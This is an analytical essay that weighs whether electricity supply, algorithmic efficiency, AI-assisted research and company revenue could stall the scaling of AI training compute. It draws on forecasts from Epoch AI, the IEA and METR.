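Electricity could become a limit later. Epoch AI and EPRI, the American electricity industry's research institute, forecast that the largest training runs would draw 4 to 16 gigawatts (GW) by 2030, with demand growing 2.2 to 2.9 times a year. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. That is growth of about 2.3 times a year, which is fast enough to meet only the low end of the forecast. Construction plans also fall behind the trend. If the record kept doubling every ten months, it would rise from 1,246 megawatts (MW) to about 4,300 MW in the 18 months to May 2028. Microsoft's Fairwater Wisconsin,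 the largest site in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), is due to reach 2,263 MW that spring.

A developer that outgrows one site can train a model across several. The training program splits each batch of text between the sites, which work separately and exchange their proposed adjustments to the parameters once per batch. Epoch AI calculated in 2024 that signals travelling around an 11,000-kilometre loop of fibre would delay each exchange by only 110 milliseconds, which leaves time for 240 million exchanges in 300 days. With 60 million tokens in each batch, that would allow a training run of about 6 × 10³¹ FLOP, far more than the power supply could support.

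Sending the data takes longer than waiting for the signal to travel. For a model with 16 trillion parameters, one modern network switch would need about five seconds per exchange, which would cap the run at 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP. But Google has already linked data centres through many switches, and more fibre costs little compared with the chips. Google also reportedly trained Gemini Ultra across several data centres. By 2030, a training run may well be too large for any single site, but this would complicate training, not stop it.

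### Whether total demand will outrun the grid

Epoch AI and EPRI found that AI's power use was split roughly equally between training, experiments and answering users. A company could therefore have enough power for its largest training run but not for everything else.

Epoch AI's 2024 analysis considered how large a run could become by 2030 under four separate limits.

| Limit | Largest run possible by 2030 (FLOP) | What the range assumes |
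|---|---|---|
| Power | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ | One developer can gather 2 to 45 GW across US sites |
| Chips | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ | 20 to 400 million H100 equivalents are available for training |
| Data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² | Text, images and video provide 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens |
| Latency | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² | Each batch takes a minimum time to pass through the model's layers |

Epoch AI considered the limits together and concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible, which would let training compute keep growing about fourfold a year. It expected power to be the first constraint and chips the second. Such a run would use 5,000 times as much compute as Llama's, but better chips, 8-bit numbers and a longer run would cut the power needed for a given amount of compute by a factor of about 24. The power required would therefore rise from Llama's 27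 MW to about 6 GW.

To estimate the power supply, Epoch AI assumed that US data centre capacity would grow 15% a year, from about 40 GW to 90 GW in 2030. Other uses would take 60 GW, leaving 30 GW for AI, ten times as much as at the end of 2023. If the largest company held a third of that and devoted 80% of its share to training, it could use 8 GW to train a model.

AI's share has grown faster than this. Epoch AI estimates that powering every AI chip sold by the end of 2025 would have taken about 30 GW worldwide. If half of those chips were in the United States, as Epoch AI and EPRI assumed in their forecast, American AI needed roughly 15 GW, compared with the 6.5 GW or so implied by the 2024 projection. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because some chips sold were not yet installed and the later estimate assumes that all of them run at full power, but these differences are unlikely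 to explain the whole gap. Ostrovsky calculates that American AI data centres could need 100 GW by 2030 if present growth continues, and thinks the country will probably manage to supply it.

The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, expects electricity use by AI-focused data centres to grow more slowly than it did in 2025, when it rose 50%. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* projects that this use will triple between 2025 and 2030, or grow about 25% a year. Over the same period, electricity use by all data centres is projected to roughly double, from 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) to 950 TWh, about 3% of world demand in 2030.

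The IEA's projection allows a rough estimate of how much the growth of computing would slow. AI chips do 26% to 40% more work per unit of energy each year, according to Epoch AI and EPRI, so 25% more electricity a year would support about 1.6 to 1.75 times as much computing each year. The computing power of AI chips sold has been growing about 2.5 times a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. That rate gives a 39-fold increase in four years, which would take between six and a half and eight years at the slower rates. Computing would still grow quickly, but it would be two and a half to four years late in reaching the level that the current trend gives for 2030.

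Electricity would cause only part of that slowdown. The IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) lists memory chips and advanced chip packaging among the bottlenecks, along with gas turbines, transformers, grid connections and transmission lines. The IEA expects the memory shortage to last until at least the end of 2027. It also warns that data centres now depend on outside investors, whose confidence could change.

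### Delay, higher price or hard stop

A power limit can delay a data centre or make it more expensive, but it would be a wall in the usual sense only if it prevented the data centre from being built.

Grid connections mostly cause delay. New American power plants were waiting an average of five years to connect in 2024, according to Epoch AI, while transmission lines took about ten years and transformers up to two. A developer can avoid much of this delay by building a gas plant on its own site. xAI, now SpaceXAI, used gas turbines to bring a 140 MW data centre online in 122 days. However, levels of nitrogen dioxide, which can aggravate respiratory diseases, rose sharply in nearby parts of Memphis.

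The IEA thinks on-site gas could supply 15 to 27 GW of data centre power by 2030, mostly in the United States. Using satellite tracking, it found that developers had begun clearing land or building at about a fifth of the planned American projects. But turbine orders rose 70% in 2025 and manufacturers are struggling to keep up, so the IEA doubts that an on-site plant always gets a data centre running sooner.

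A private plant also costs more because it has to cope with breakdowns and sudden swings in demand. The IEA calculates that a developer needs 30% to 70% more generating capacity than the data centre uses. Even so, the plant costs far less than the chips. In 2024, Epoch AI put the cost of a gas plant without carbon capture at about $900 per kilowatt, and that of H100s at about $17,000 per kilowatt of power they require. With 70% extra capacity, the plant would cost $1,530 per kilowatt the data centre uses, or 9% as much as the chips. Turbines are probably more expensive now, but their price would have to rise many times over to match the cost of the chips.

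The cost of power will grow relative to the cost of chips, because the price of each operation is falling faster than the energy it uses. By 2030 a dollar spent on chips should buy eight times as many operations, each using a quarter of the energy, so the chips it buys will use twice as much power. Epoch AI expected power, including fuel, to cost about 40% as much as the chips by then. That would be a substantial expense, but a developer willing to pay for the chips could probably afford it.

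Long construction times could slow growth even if power were affordable. If each site is ten times larger than the last and the developer waits until one has proved worthwhile before starting the next, computing capacity can grow 3.2-fold a year with two-year builds but only 1.8-fold with four-year builds. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* cited Meta's Hyperion as a slow build, with more than 1.5 GW expected in late 2029 or 2030. Epoch AI now expects 1.632 GW there earlier, in 2028, though this is only one site and the date could slip again.

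The length of a queue also exaggerates the shortage. In Britain, 140 proposed data centre schemes could require 50 GW, 5 GW more than the country's current peak demand, according to the IET's *IEA warns AI data centre electricity use will triple by 2030*. All the world's data centres drew an average of 55 GW in 2025, based on the IEA's figure of 485 TWh. Developers are very unlikely to build anything close to another 50 GW in Britain alone, so many of these proposals will probably never be built.

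Existing grids also have spare capacity outside peak hours. Ostrovsky reports that American data centres could free up 76 GW of it by partly shutting down at the busiest times, giving up 0.25% of their annual energy use. The IEA recommends faster connections for sites that agree to such cuts. The cuts are difficult in practice because training needs steady power, and Ostrovsky notes that data centres would already be making them if they were easy.

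Local opposition is harder to overcome with money. On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states considered 41 local measures to restrict data centre construction (Political Wire, 2026, *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*, citing CNBC). They sided against data centres on 40 of them (Stanciuc, 2026, *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*). Their concerns included electricity bills, land use and local control (Betz, 2026, *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*).

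The evidence on bills is mixed. A 2025 study by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, which Ostrovsky cites, found that states with growing electricity demand tended to have lower average retail prices, because more customers shared the cost of the grid. More recently, wholesale prices in a group of mid-Atlantic and Midwestern states rose 76% in a year, and an independent market monitor attributed up to a quarter of the rise to data centres. Analysts dispute that share, but voters can block projects before the dispute is settled.

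A local measure can stop one site but only delay the industry, because developers can build elsewhere. State governments could do more. In Texas, Senator-elect James Talarico wants to end a sales tax exemption for data centres that will cost the state a projected $3.3 billion. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) reports that Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa called during the campaign for a moratorium until the legislature could pass restrictions. Ending the exemption would make building more expensive, while a moratorium would halt at least some of it. Epoch AI tracks more large AI data centres in Texas than in any other state, so a moratorium there would matter far more than most local votes. But it could cap AI computing nationally only if it lasted for years and other states followed.

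### The energy cost of small exponents

A physical argument for a limit would apply even if developers could build wherever they liked. In *On the Smallness of the Large Language Models Scaling Exponents*, Succi, Coveney and Hansen (2026) start from a scaling law for loss, L = A/N^α, where N can be data, parameters or compute. They put the exponent α at 0.05 to 0.10. Halving the loss then requires 2^(1/α) times the resources, or 1,024 times as much at an exponent of 0.10. They argue that the resources needed for each improvement make the "bigger is better" approach "a sure recipe for energy burnout". They don't claim there is a wall, since they accept that loss keeps falling as models grow.

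The size of the exponent makes an enormous difference to the energy. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP on GB300s, at 25 MW for 100 days, uses about 0.06 TWh. With no improvement in chips or methods, halving the *reducible* loss, the part above the floor E, would require:

| Exponent for compute | Increase in compute | Energy for the larger run |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1,048,576 times | about 62,000 TWh |
| 0.10 | 1,024 times | about 60 TWh |
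| 0.154 | about 90 times | about 5 TWh |

The first run would use roughly twice the electricity the IEA expects the world to use in 2030. The second would use about an eighth of what all data centres used in 2025, which is a great deal for one model but physically possible. The 0.154 in the last row comes from the constants Hoffmann and colleagues fitted. Their formula includes the floor E, which Succi and colleagues call a "pedestal". Critics had objected that leaving out this floor makes the exponent look too small.

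Succi and colleagues reply that the floor makes matters worse. As a model grows, the floor accounts for more of its remaining loss, so the same proportional fall in total loss takes more and more compute. Their arithmetic is right. With Hoffmann and colleagues' constants, the predicted fall in loss for a run with ten times GPT-4's compute is 2.3%, which corresponds to an effective exponent of just 0.01.

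But at that size the floor makes up most of the loss, so no amount of energy could halve the total. A small effective exponent is partly a sign that a model already predicts text almost as well as anything can. Succi and colleagues think a sound numerical method should be able to drive its error to zero, as good methods for solving physics equations do. That standard is reasonable for an equation with an exact answer, but not for ordinary text. A model can also become much more useful without halving its loss. The same formula predicts that loss fell only about 8% between GPT-3 and GPT-4.

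Succi and colleagues also give a theoretical reason for small exponents, drawn from earlier work by Utkarsh Sharma and Jared Kaplan. One way to fit data is to divide the space they occupy into small cells and fit a simple function within each one. If the data vary in d independent ways, halving the width of the cells requires 2^d times as many of them but cuts the squared error only 16-fold. The exponent is therefore about 4/d, which is below 0.10 when d exceeds 40. They put d at around 100 for language models. The exponent would be lower still for data that vary abruptly, as turbulent fluids do, though Succi and colleagues do not claim that language behaves like turbulence.

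This theory is hard to reconcile with measurements that allow for a floor in the loss. Under the 4/d rule, Hoffmann and colleagues' exponents of 0.34 for parameters and 0.28 for data would imply that d is only about 12 to 14. Either the reducible loss does not follow that rule, or language is much simpler, in this sense, than Succi and colleagues suppose.

The most important reply is that a scaling law describes one method, and a better method shifts the whole curve. If, for illustration, better methods cut the compute needed for a given loss threefold every year while chips became 1.4 times as energy-efficient, the energy needed for that loss would fall 4.2-fold a year. In about five years, a run that would now take 1,024 times as much energy as today's run would take no more than today's run does. Succi and colleagues don't estimate how fast such improvements arrive, so a small exponent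 alone cannot show that scaling will become unsustainable. Their argument would be much stronger if methods and chips stopped improving.

The IEA finds that the energy an AI system uses for a given task has been falling at least tenfold a year, although this covers using models, not training them. Total consumption has still risen, partly because reasoning, video and work by agents can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text answer. A large efficiency gain can therefore make more capable models practical to run without reducing the demand for power.

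### The power claims on the four tests

Epoch AI and the IEA forecast power needs and bottlenecks, not a stall in AI, so the scores in the first two rows are for claims that people could base on the two organizations' figures.

| Claim | Mechanism | Scope | Timing | Economics | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One run will outgrow any single site by 2030 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| Power and supply bottlenecks will slow data centre growth to 2030 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 6 |
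| Small exponents will make scaling unaffordable in energy | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

Each of the three claims is about something measurable, but none comes with a good argument that developers will lack a substitute. Developers can link sites, generate their own power or use more efficient methods. All three claims score 2 for scope because each concerns one input or one approach to building models.

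Readers can check the two dated claims against the size of the largest site and the IEA's figure of 950 TWh. Both claims score 1 for economics because Epoch AI and the IEA discuss the cost of power and the need for investment but do not compare what an AI system costs with what its users pay. Succi and colleagues give no date or price and do not convert the extra resources into energy.

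## Whether better methods can replace a scarce input

A shortage of power, chips or text limits the size of a training run, but developers keep finding methods that get the same result from a smaller run. A shortage stalls AI only if better methods can't make up for it. Every wall claim scored so far got just 1 for mechanism because its proponents gave no good reason to think better methods can't do so.

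### Effective compute

Researchers combine size and method in a quantity called effective compute:

$$\text{effective compute} = \text{physical compute}\times\text{algorithmic efficiency}$$

Physical compute is the number of operations a developer performs in training. Algorithmic efficiency is how many times fewer operations current methods need than an earlier year's methods to reach the same result. If methods have become six times as efficient since that year, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP achieves what would have taken 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP with the earlier methods.

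Suppose physical compute has been growing fivefold a year and efficiency sixfold, so effective compute has been growing thirtyfold a year. The table shows the total growth in effective compute if both trends continue, if physical compute stops growing, and if efficiency gains then fade as well.

| Years from now | Both keep growing | Physical compute stops | Physical compute stops and efficiency gains fade |
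|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 times | 6 times | 6 times |
| 2 | 900 times | 36 times | 15 times |
| 3 | 27,000 times | 216 times | 23 times |
| 4 | 810,000 times | 1,296 times | 29 times |

In the last column, each year's gain is the square root of the previous year's (6x, then 2.4x, then 1.6x), so the cumulative gain never exceeds 36x.

The slowdown in the middle column is smaller than it looks, because capability rises roughly with the logarithm of effective compute. On that scale a sixfold increase is worth 53% of a thirtyfold one, so AI would keep improving at a little over half its former speed. Only the last column would be a stall, since all future progress there adds up to what the developer used to achieve in about 13 months.

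Better methods ease some shortages more than others. A training run that needs a sixth of the operations needs about a sixth of the electricity on the same chips, but it may not need less text. Stricter filtering, for instance, saves compute but can worsen a shortage of text.

### How fast efficiency has grown

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated efficiency from benchmark scores. They put 179 models on a common capability scale, using the method behind Epoch AI's index but different units. GPT-4 scores 1.60 on it and GPT-5 scores 2.65. They then assumed that

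$$c = k\,\ln F + b$$

where c is a model's capability, F is its training compute, k is how much capability extra compute buys, and b is the quality of the method.

To find k, they compared models of different sizes within three generations of Meta's Llama, because the models in each generation share a recipe. The average was 0.168. They could then work out b for each leading model from its capability and compute, and found that it rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell each year by a factor of

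$$e^{0.297/0.168}\approx 6$$

The frontier as a whole rose by 0.55 a year, about the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, so better methods accounted for a little over half of the progress.

The factor of six is very uncertain because k appears in an exponent. The first two Llama generations give factors of five and four, but Llama 3.1 gives 20. Its larger models gained less from their extra compute, so the calculation attributes more of the progress to methods. Allowing for statistical error, the estimates range from 1 (no improvement) to 50.

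Earlier estimates were lower. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) reported a 44-fold gain in image recognition over seven years, or about 1.7 times a year. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) put the gain in pretraining at about three times a year between 2012 and 2023.

A much higher estimate, a gain of 16 to 60 times a year, comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from advanced AI. The paper tracks the least compute any model has needed to reach a given level, including levels earlier models had already reached. Catching up is easier than leading, since a follower can copy published methods or train on the leader's outputs. The estimate is also too high if the first model to reach a level wasted compute. It is therefore a poor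 guide to how fast a leading developer could advance on a fixed budget.

Kaplan, who can see Anthropic's own figures, wrote in December 2026 that algorithmic progress has been the main source of recent growth in capability. He also confirmed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), he argues that training compute is no longer a sufficient indicator of what a model can do.

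A rough calculation supports him. By outside estimates, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP is about five times the size of GPT-4's. With k at 0.168, five times the compute adds 0.27 to GPT-4's capability, bringing it to 1.87, slightly above GPT-4o's 1.77. If a Claude model of that size only matched GPT-5, at 2.65, about three quarters of its lead over GPT-4 would come from something other than the size of the run.

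That "something other" includes better text, reinforcement learning tasks and training on a larger model's outputs. All of these take compute, as do the experiments used to develop a model's training recipe, but the compute total for one model may not include any of it. Kaplan himself thinks compute may still be the most important resource for AI research.

### Methods that pay off only at large scale

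Efficiency might not keep improving if physical compute stopped growing. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to account for an estimated 22,000-fold gain in pretraining efficiency between 2012 and 2023. They trained small models with and without individual improvements, such as a newer optimizer (the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters). Most improvements cut the compute needed by less than half. Together, the improvements gave a 7.9-fold gain, less than the 21.7-fold gain expected from multiplying their separate effects.

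Much of the missing gain appeared only in larger runs. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, largely replaced an older design called the LSTM after 2017. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* puts the transformer's advantage in these experiments at about six times for runs of 10¹⁵ FLOP and 28 times for runs of 10¹⁷. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate this to 352 times at the compute levels of 2023. The Chinchilla rule for balancing parameters and text also helps more in larger runs. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that these two changes account for 88% of the gain they could explain, measured in logarithms.

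A method like this makes efficiency appear to grow every year without anyone inventing anything. The transformer's advantage rose from 6 to 28 while compute rose a hundredfold, so it is roughly proportional to compute to the power 0.33. If compute grows 4.1 times a year, the advantage grows by

$$4.1^{0.33}\approx 1.6$$

times a year, all from one invention in 2017. When compute stops growing, so does the advantage. The measured rate also depends on the comparison. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger transformers that use only part of the network for each token. Measured against LSTMs, their efficiency grows 63% a year. Measured against ordinary transformers, it stays at a constant factor of two.

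If most progress in methods works this way, a limit on compute would slow growth in both factors of effective compute, the physical compute itself and the efficiency of the methods that use it. Researchers could also miss good methods, because those limited to small runs may never learn that a method works well in large ones.

Tom Davidson of Forethought accepts that the bias exists but thinks it is small in the figures AI companies use. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an example with invented numbers. A company trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026. The 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the new model, so efficiency seems to have risen 3.3-fold. To remove the bias, the company trains another model with the 2026 methods but only 10²⁵ FLOP. The 2025 methods would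 have needed 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match this one, so the gain at fixed compute is 2.5-fold. The difference is modest because compute only tripled between the 2025 and 2026 models, whereas the LSTM comparison spans many powers of ten.

Davidson is guessing how companies measure progress, and he asks them to publish the second calculation. But his argument weakens the pessimistic reading. A developer stuck at 10²⁶ FLOP could still test new methods at that size and would get their full benefit there. It would lose only the extra benefit that older methods bring as runs grow.

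Runs of a fixed size provide some direct evidence. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, Patel and Han report a 12-fold gain from newer text and a 3.7-fold gain from newer designs. Multiplied together, these give a gain of about 44-fold over six years, or 1.9-fold a year.

The next table shows how much a freeze on physical compute would slow progress under each assumption, relative to thirtyfold annual growth in effective compute.

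| Assumption about efficiency when compute is fixed | Efficiency gain per year | Speed of progress after the freeze |
|---|---|---|
| The whole sixfold gain continues | 6 times | 53% |
| It shrinks in the same proportion as in Davidson's example | 3.9 times | 40% |
| It matches Patel and Han's small pretraining runs | 1.9 times | 19% |
| Only the 12% that did not depend on scale in 2012–2023 continues | 1.2 times | 6% |

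The last row would be close to a stall, but it is probably too pessimistic. The 12% comes from a period that included the switch to transformers. The largest model in the experiments had only 29 million parameters, so the estimate for 2023 rests on a long extrapolation. The study also covers only the period before reasoning models, which, by an estimate it cites, are equivalent to using ten times the pretraining compute. The critique *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims* lists many methods in DeepSeek's and Moonshot's models that Gundlach and colleagues did not test, including newer optimizers and ways of predicting several tokens at once. The study's account is therefore incomplete, but the untested methods could depend on scale too.

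The third row leaves out reinforcement learning, so its figure is probably too low as well. A freeze would most likely cut the speed of progress by more than half but not end it, though the evidence is too thin to say much more.

### When AI does part of the research

All these rates describe periods when people did nearly all the research. If AI systems now do a growing share of it, methods could improve faster than before, even with fixed compute.

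METR's assessment of Anthropic is the most detailed evidence on this. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks, from August to October 2026. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models.

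The estimate of a doubled pace comes mainly from Anthropic's capability index. Scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. If compute had accounted for half of Anthropic's progress and its contribution stayed the same, a doubled pace would mean that everything else contributed three times as much as before. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but thinks other factors were important in late 2025. But it found that AI on its own could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model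 training.

Anthropic redacted METR's estimates of algorithmic progress, several intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. These would best show how far better methods can replace compute, though METR says much of the redacted evidence could be interpreted in more than one way. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of its compute split between safety and capabilities before METR had reached a conclusion.

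The index can falsely show an acceleration. Ho and colleagues tested a similar index on simulated data that contained no acceleration, and their method still detected one in 38% of cases on average. That rate doesn't apply directly to METR's estimate, because METR also used interviews and internal data.

METR's chart can be read in other ways. dprkay (2026) redrew it in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that it also fits a jump when Anthropic introduced Mythos, a new class of model, followed by growth 1.6 times as fast as before. dprkay adds that hiring may have helped, since two of the eleven researchers METR quotes ranked it as the first or one of the top two causes. nostalgebraist's explanation, that Anthropic scaled up reinforcement learning a year after OpenAI, would also produce a single doubling. The acceleration remains under each of these readings, but AI accounts for less of it.

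### Why faster researchers may not be enough

Ramez Naam, a technology writer and novelist, doubts that AI can keep speeding up its own development. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), he estimates that the loop in which better AI produces still better AI would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He argues that ideas get harder to find, so keeping the same pace takes exponentially more resources.

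A simple model of feedback shows what that means. Suppose the loop has a strength g, so that an initial gain of 1 leads to a further gain of g, then g², and so on. The total is

$$1+g+g^2+\dots=\frac{1}{1-g}$$

as long as g is below 1. If the loop has to be five times stronger to reach 1, then g is 0.2 and the total is 1.25. If it has to be ten times stronger, g is 0.1 and the total is 1.11. AI help would then add 11% to 25% to each gain that came from elsewhere, but it could not keep progress going alone.

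Naam published this in September 2026. One of his arguments was that AI progress showed no sign of accelerating, and METR's estimate has since weakened it. The rest of his case doesn't depend on that argument, because AI help can double the pace for a while and still run into diminishing returns. He expects progress to be extremely rapid by the standards of almost any other technology, not to stall, and he admits that he may be underestimating AI, as many forecasters have. His suggestion that better AI may be needed just to maintain the pace gives more support to forecasts of a stall, because it implies that progress would slow if AI's help stopped growing.

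Experiments are the likeliest reason why it might stop. A researcher with an idea for a better method has to train models to test it, and AI cannot make those runs free. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses this formula for the rate at which methods improve:

$$\text{progress} \propto (\text{research labour})^{0.55}\times(\text{research compute})^{0.45}$$

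If AI multiplies labour by 10 and research compute stays the same, progress speeds up 3.5-fold; multiplying labour by 100 speeds it up only 12.6-fold. Tadepalli argues that Anthropic had good reason to expand its research compute as AI made its researchers more productive. After allowing for that expansion, he attributes less than half of the acceleration to AI, compared with METR's 80%. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, which is different from research compute.

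The formula may overstate how much labour can do, since it allows enough extra thinking to make up for any shortage of experiments. Thomas Kwa of METR considers a strict bottleneck, where each kind of work needs the other. If coding takes half of a team's time and the remaining work cannot go faster, even instant coding would at most double the team's output. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that making engineers 1.6 times as fast speeds up overall AI progress by only 15% to 20%. Engineering is only part of research labour, which is itself only one input to better methods.

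*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) treats better methods as even more dependent on compute. In its model, spending on compute also drives algorithmic progress, so the growth rate of METR's time horizon is proportional to that of compute. If compute took twice as long to double, so would the time horizon. The main evidence is that both grew at steady rates between 2019 and 2025, which is consistent with many explanations. The model's assumptions also rule out progress that sustains itself through software alone, so it cannot show that such progress is impossible.

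*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. A year is a short period, and Anthropic's research compute may still have been growing throughout the assessment. Nobody has yet observed a leading developer with plenty of AI researchers and no additional compute.

### What a wall claim has to show about substitutes

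The limits on data, pretraining and reinforcement learning largely don't reduce the compute available for research. A developer that ran short of text could use more of its chips for experiments on how to use text better. A power or chip shortage is more serious because it would restrict both training and experiments, which would slow the search for a way around the shortage.

Anyone who predicts a stall from such a shortage needs to show that efficiency would grow slowly once compute stopped growing. Davidson's calculation would provide a test. If developers trained models with each year's methods on the previous year's compute and found gains of only about 1.2 times a year, a compute limit would nearly end progress, whereas gains of six times a year would mean it slowed by about half. Anyone predicting a stall also needs to explain why help from AI would not increase those gains.

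This makes paradigm scope harder to satisfy than it looks. A claim about one input scores 2 because it is narrow, but the conclusion that AI will stall depends on what every other method can do. Lohn and Musser correctly forecast slower growth in training compute, but AI kept improving. A forecaster who goes beyond the narrow claim to predict a stall in AI as a whole has to rule out substitutes for the scarce input.

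Earlier forecasters faced part of this problem. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* reports that algorithms for some classic computing problems improved for decades at about the same rate as chips. Lighthill argued against the substitutes he knew of, which were faster computers and rules of thumb. By 2020, when Thompson and colleagues wrote their forecast, they could have known that image recognition had become dozens of times more efficient in seven years, and they sensibly limited their forecast to existing methods.

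None of these forecasters had to allow for AI that did a measurable share of AI research. I. J. Good had imagined machines that would speed up science, but the programs that ALPAC and Lighthill reviewed could not help anyone design a better program. Their forecasts were accurate when new methods came only as fast as people could find them, so those forecasts are a weaker guide to how long a shortage would hold back developers now.

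## Whether revenue can pay for further scaling

Larger training runs cost money, and so do the experiments that lead to better methods. If spending on them stopped growing, scaling would slow even without a technical limit. A developer funds this spending from sales and from investors, lenders or, at a company like Google, an older and profitable business. Investors and lenders provide money because they expect later sales to repay them. If they lose that confidence, spending can grow only as fast as sales.

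### What happens to compute when spending levels off

The growth of compute is the product of two rates:

$$\text{compute growth}=\text{spending growth}\times\text{growth in compute per dollar}$$

The computing power behind notable AI models has grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year since 2022, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Epoch AI's projection of chip prices to 2030 implies that a dollar buys about 1.4 times as much compute each year. If both rates hold, spending on compute grows by a factor of about 2.4 a year. The table applies these rates to a developer that now spends $1 billion a year on compute.

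| Years from now | Budget if spending keeps growing | Compute it buys | Compute if the budget stays at $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2.4 billion | 3.3 times | 1.4 times |
| 2 | $5.6 billion | 11 times | 2.0 times |
| 3 | $13 billion | 36 times | 2.7 times |
| 4 | $31 billion | 119 times | 3.8 times |
| 5 | $73 billion | 391 times | 5.4 times |

At the old pace, compute grows tenfold in just under two years. On a flat budget it takes nearly seven.

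The last column describes a developer that rents its chips. If a developer buys them instead, its compute growth would slow more gradually, because each year's purchases add to the chips it already has. If chips last six years, its total compute would still grow by a factor of 2.0 in the first year of flat spending, 1.7 in the second and 1.6 in the third.

Capability would slow less than compute, because methods would keep improving. If their efficiency still grew sixfold each year, AI would progress at about 71% of its former speed. If it grew only 1.9-fold, as in Patel and Han's small runs, the figure would be 33%. The lower figure may be more accurate, since a flat budget also limits the experiments that produce new methods.

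A single training run still costs little compared with what the leading developers spend. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 28 million chip-hours on NVIDIA's GB300, which costs roughly $100 million at an assumed $3.50 an hour. Anthropic spent more than $17 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first nine months of 2026. It could therefore pay for a run ten times larger, at about $1 billion, without new investors. A run a hundred times larger would cost $10 billion and leave less money for experiments and for the chips that serve customers.

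### What the largest companies are spending

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent over $210 billion on capital investment in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). They expect to spend $720 to $740 billion over the whole year, mostly on data centres and the equipment inside them.

Fitzgerald thinks spending of a trillion dollars is likely in 2027, an increase of about 37%. With chips 1.4 times cheaper, that would buy 1.9 times as much compute as in 2026. The same calculation gives 2.6 times for the 84% rise, so record spending could still mean slower growth in compute. Growth would hardly slow under the higher industry forecast of $1.3 trillion, reported by the Chinese financial news outlet Yicai in *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负* (2026). Both calculations may be too generous, because memory chips and other data centre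 inputs have become more expensive, as Carollo, Crane and colleagues note in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (2026), a Federal Reserve staff paper.

The four companies have paid for much of this from their own profits, but little of that money is left. Their free cash flow, the cash that remains after running costs and investment, was $62 billion in the year to September, 70% less than the year before. In the third quarter it was negative at Amazon, Google and Meta. According to Yicai, the credit rating agency S&P expects the four companies, along with Oracle and SpaceX, to have negative free cash flow in 2026 and 2027 and to recover by 2029. Further growth will therefore depend more on lenders and new sales.

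Amazon's cloud sales grew 39% in a year, Microsoft Azure's 48% and Google Cloud's 103%. Together the three businesses took in about $110 billion in the third quarter, $39 billion more than a year earlier, or $157 billion more at an annual rate. The three companies plan to invest about $590 billion in 2026. If everything they bought lasted six years, as Google assumes its servers will, that would cost them $98 billion a year. The extra sales would cover this and leave $59 billion for power, staff and interest.

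This calculation makes AI revenue look healthier than it is. Some of the growth has nothing to do with AI, and Google's includes sales of its own AI chips. AI developers are also among the biggest cloud customers, and they pay partly with investors' money. If investors stopped funding them, some of the sales that seem to justify the data centres would disappear.

### OpenAI and Anthropic

In September 2026, Axios reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue (a recent month's sales multiplied by twelve) was nearing $70 billion (Mills, 2026, *Scoop*). In October, OpenAI told investors that the September figure was almost $50 billion, a source told Reuters. The higher figure had counted sales through partners in full, as Anthropic does, according to a second Axios article, *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (2026).

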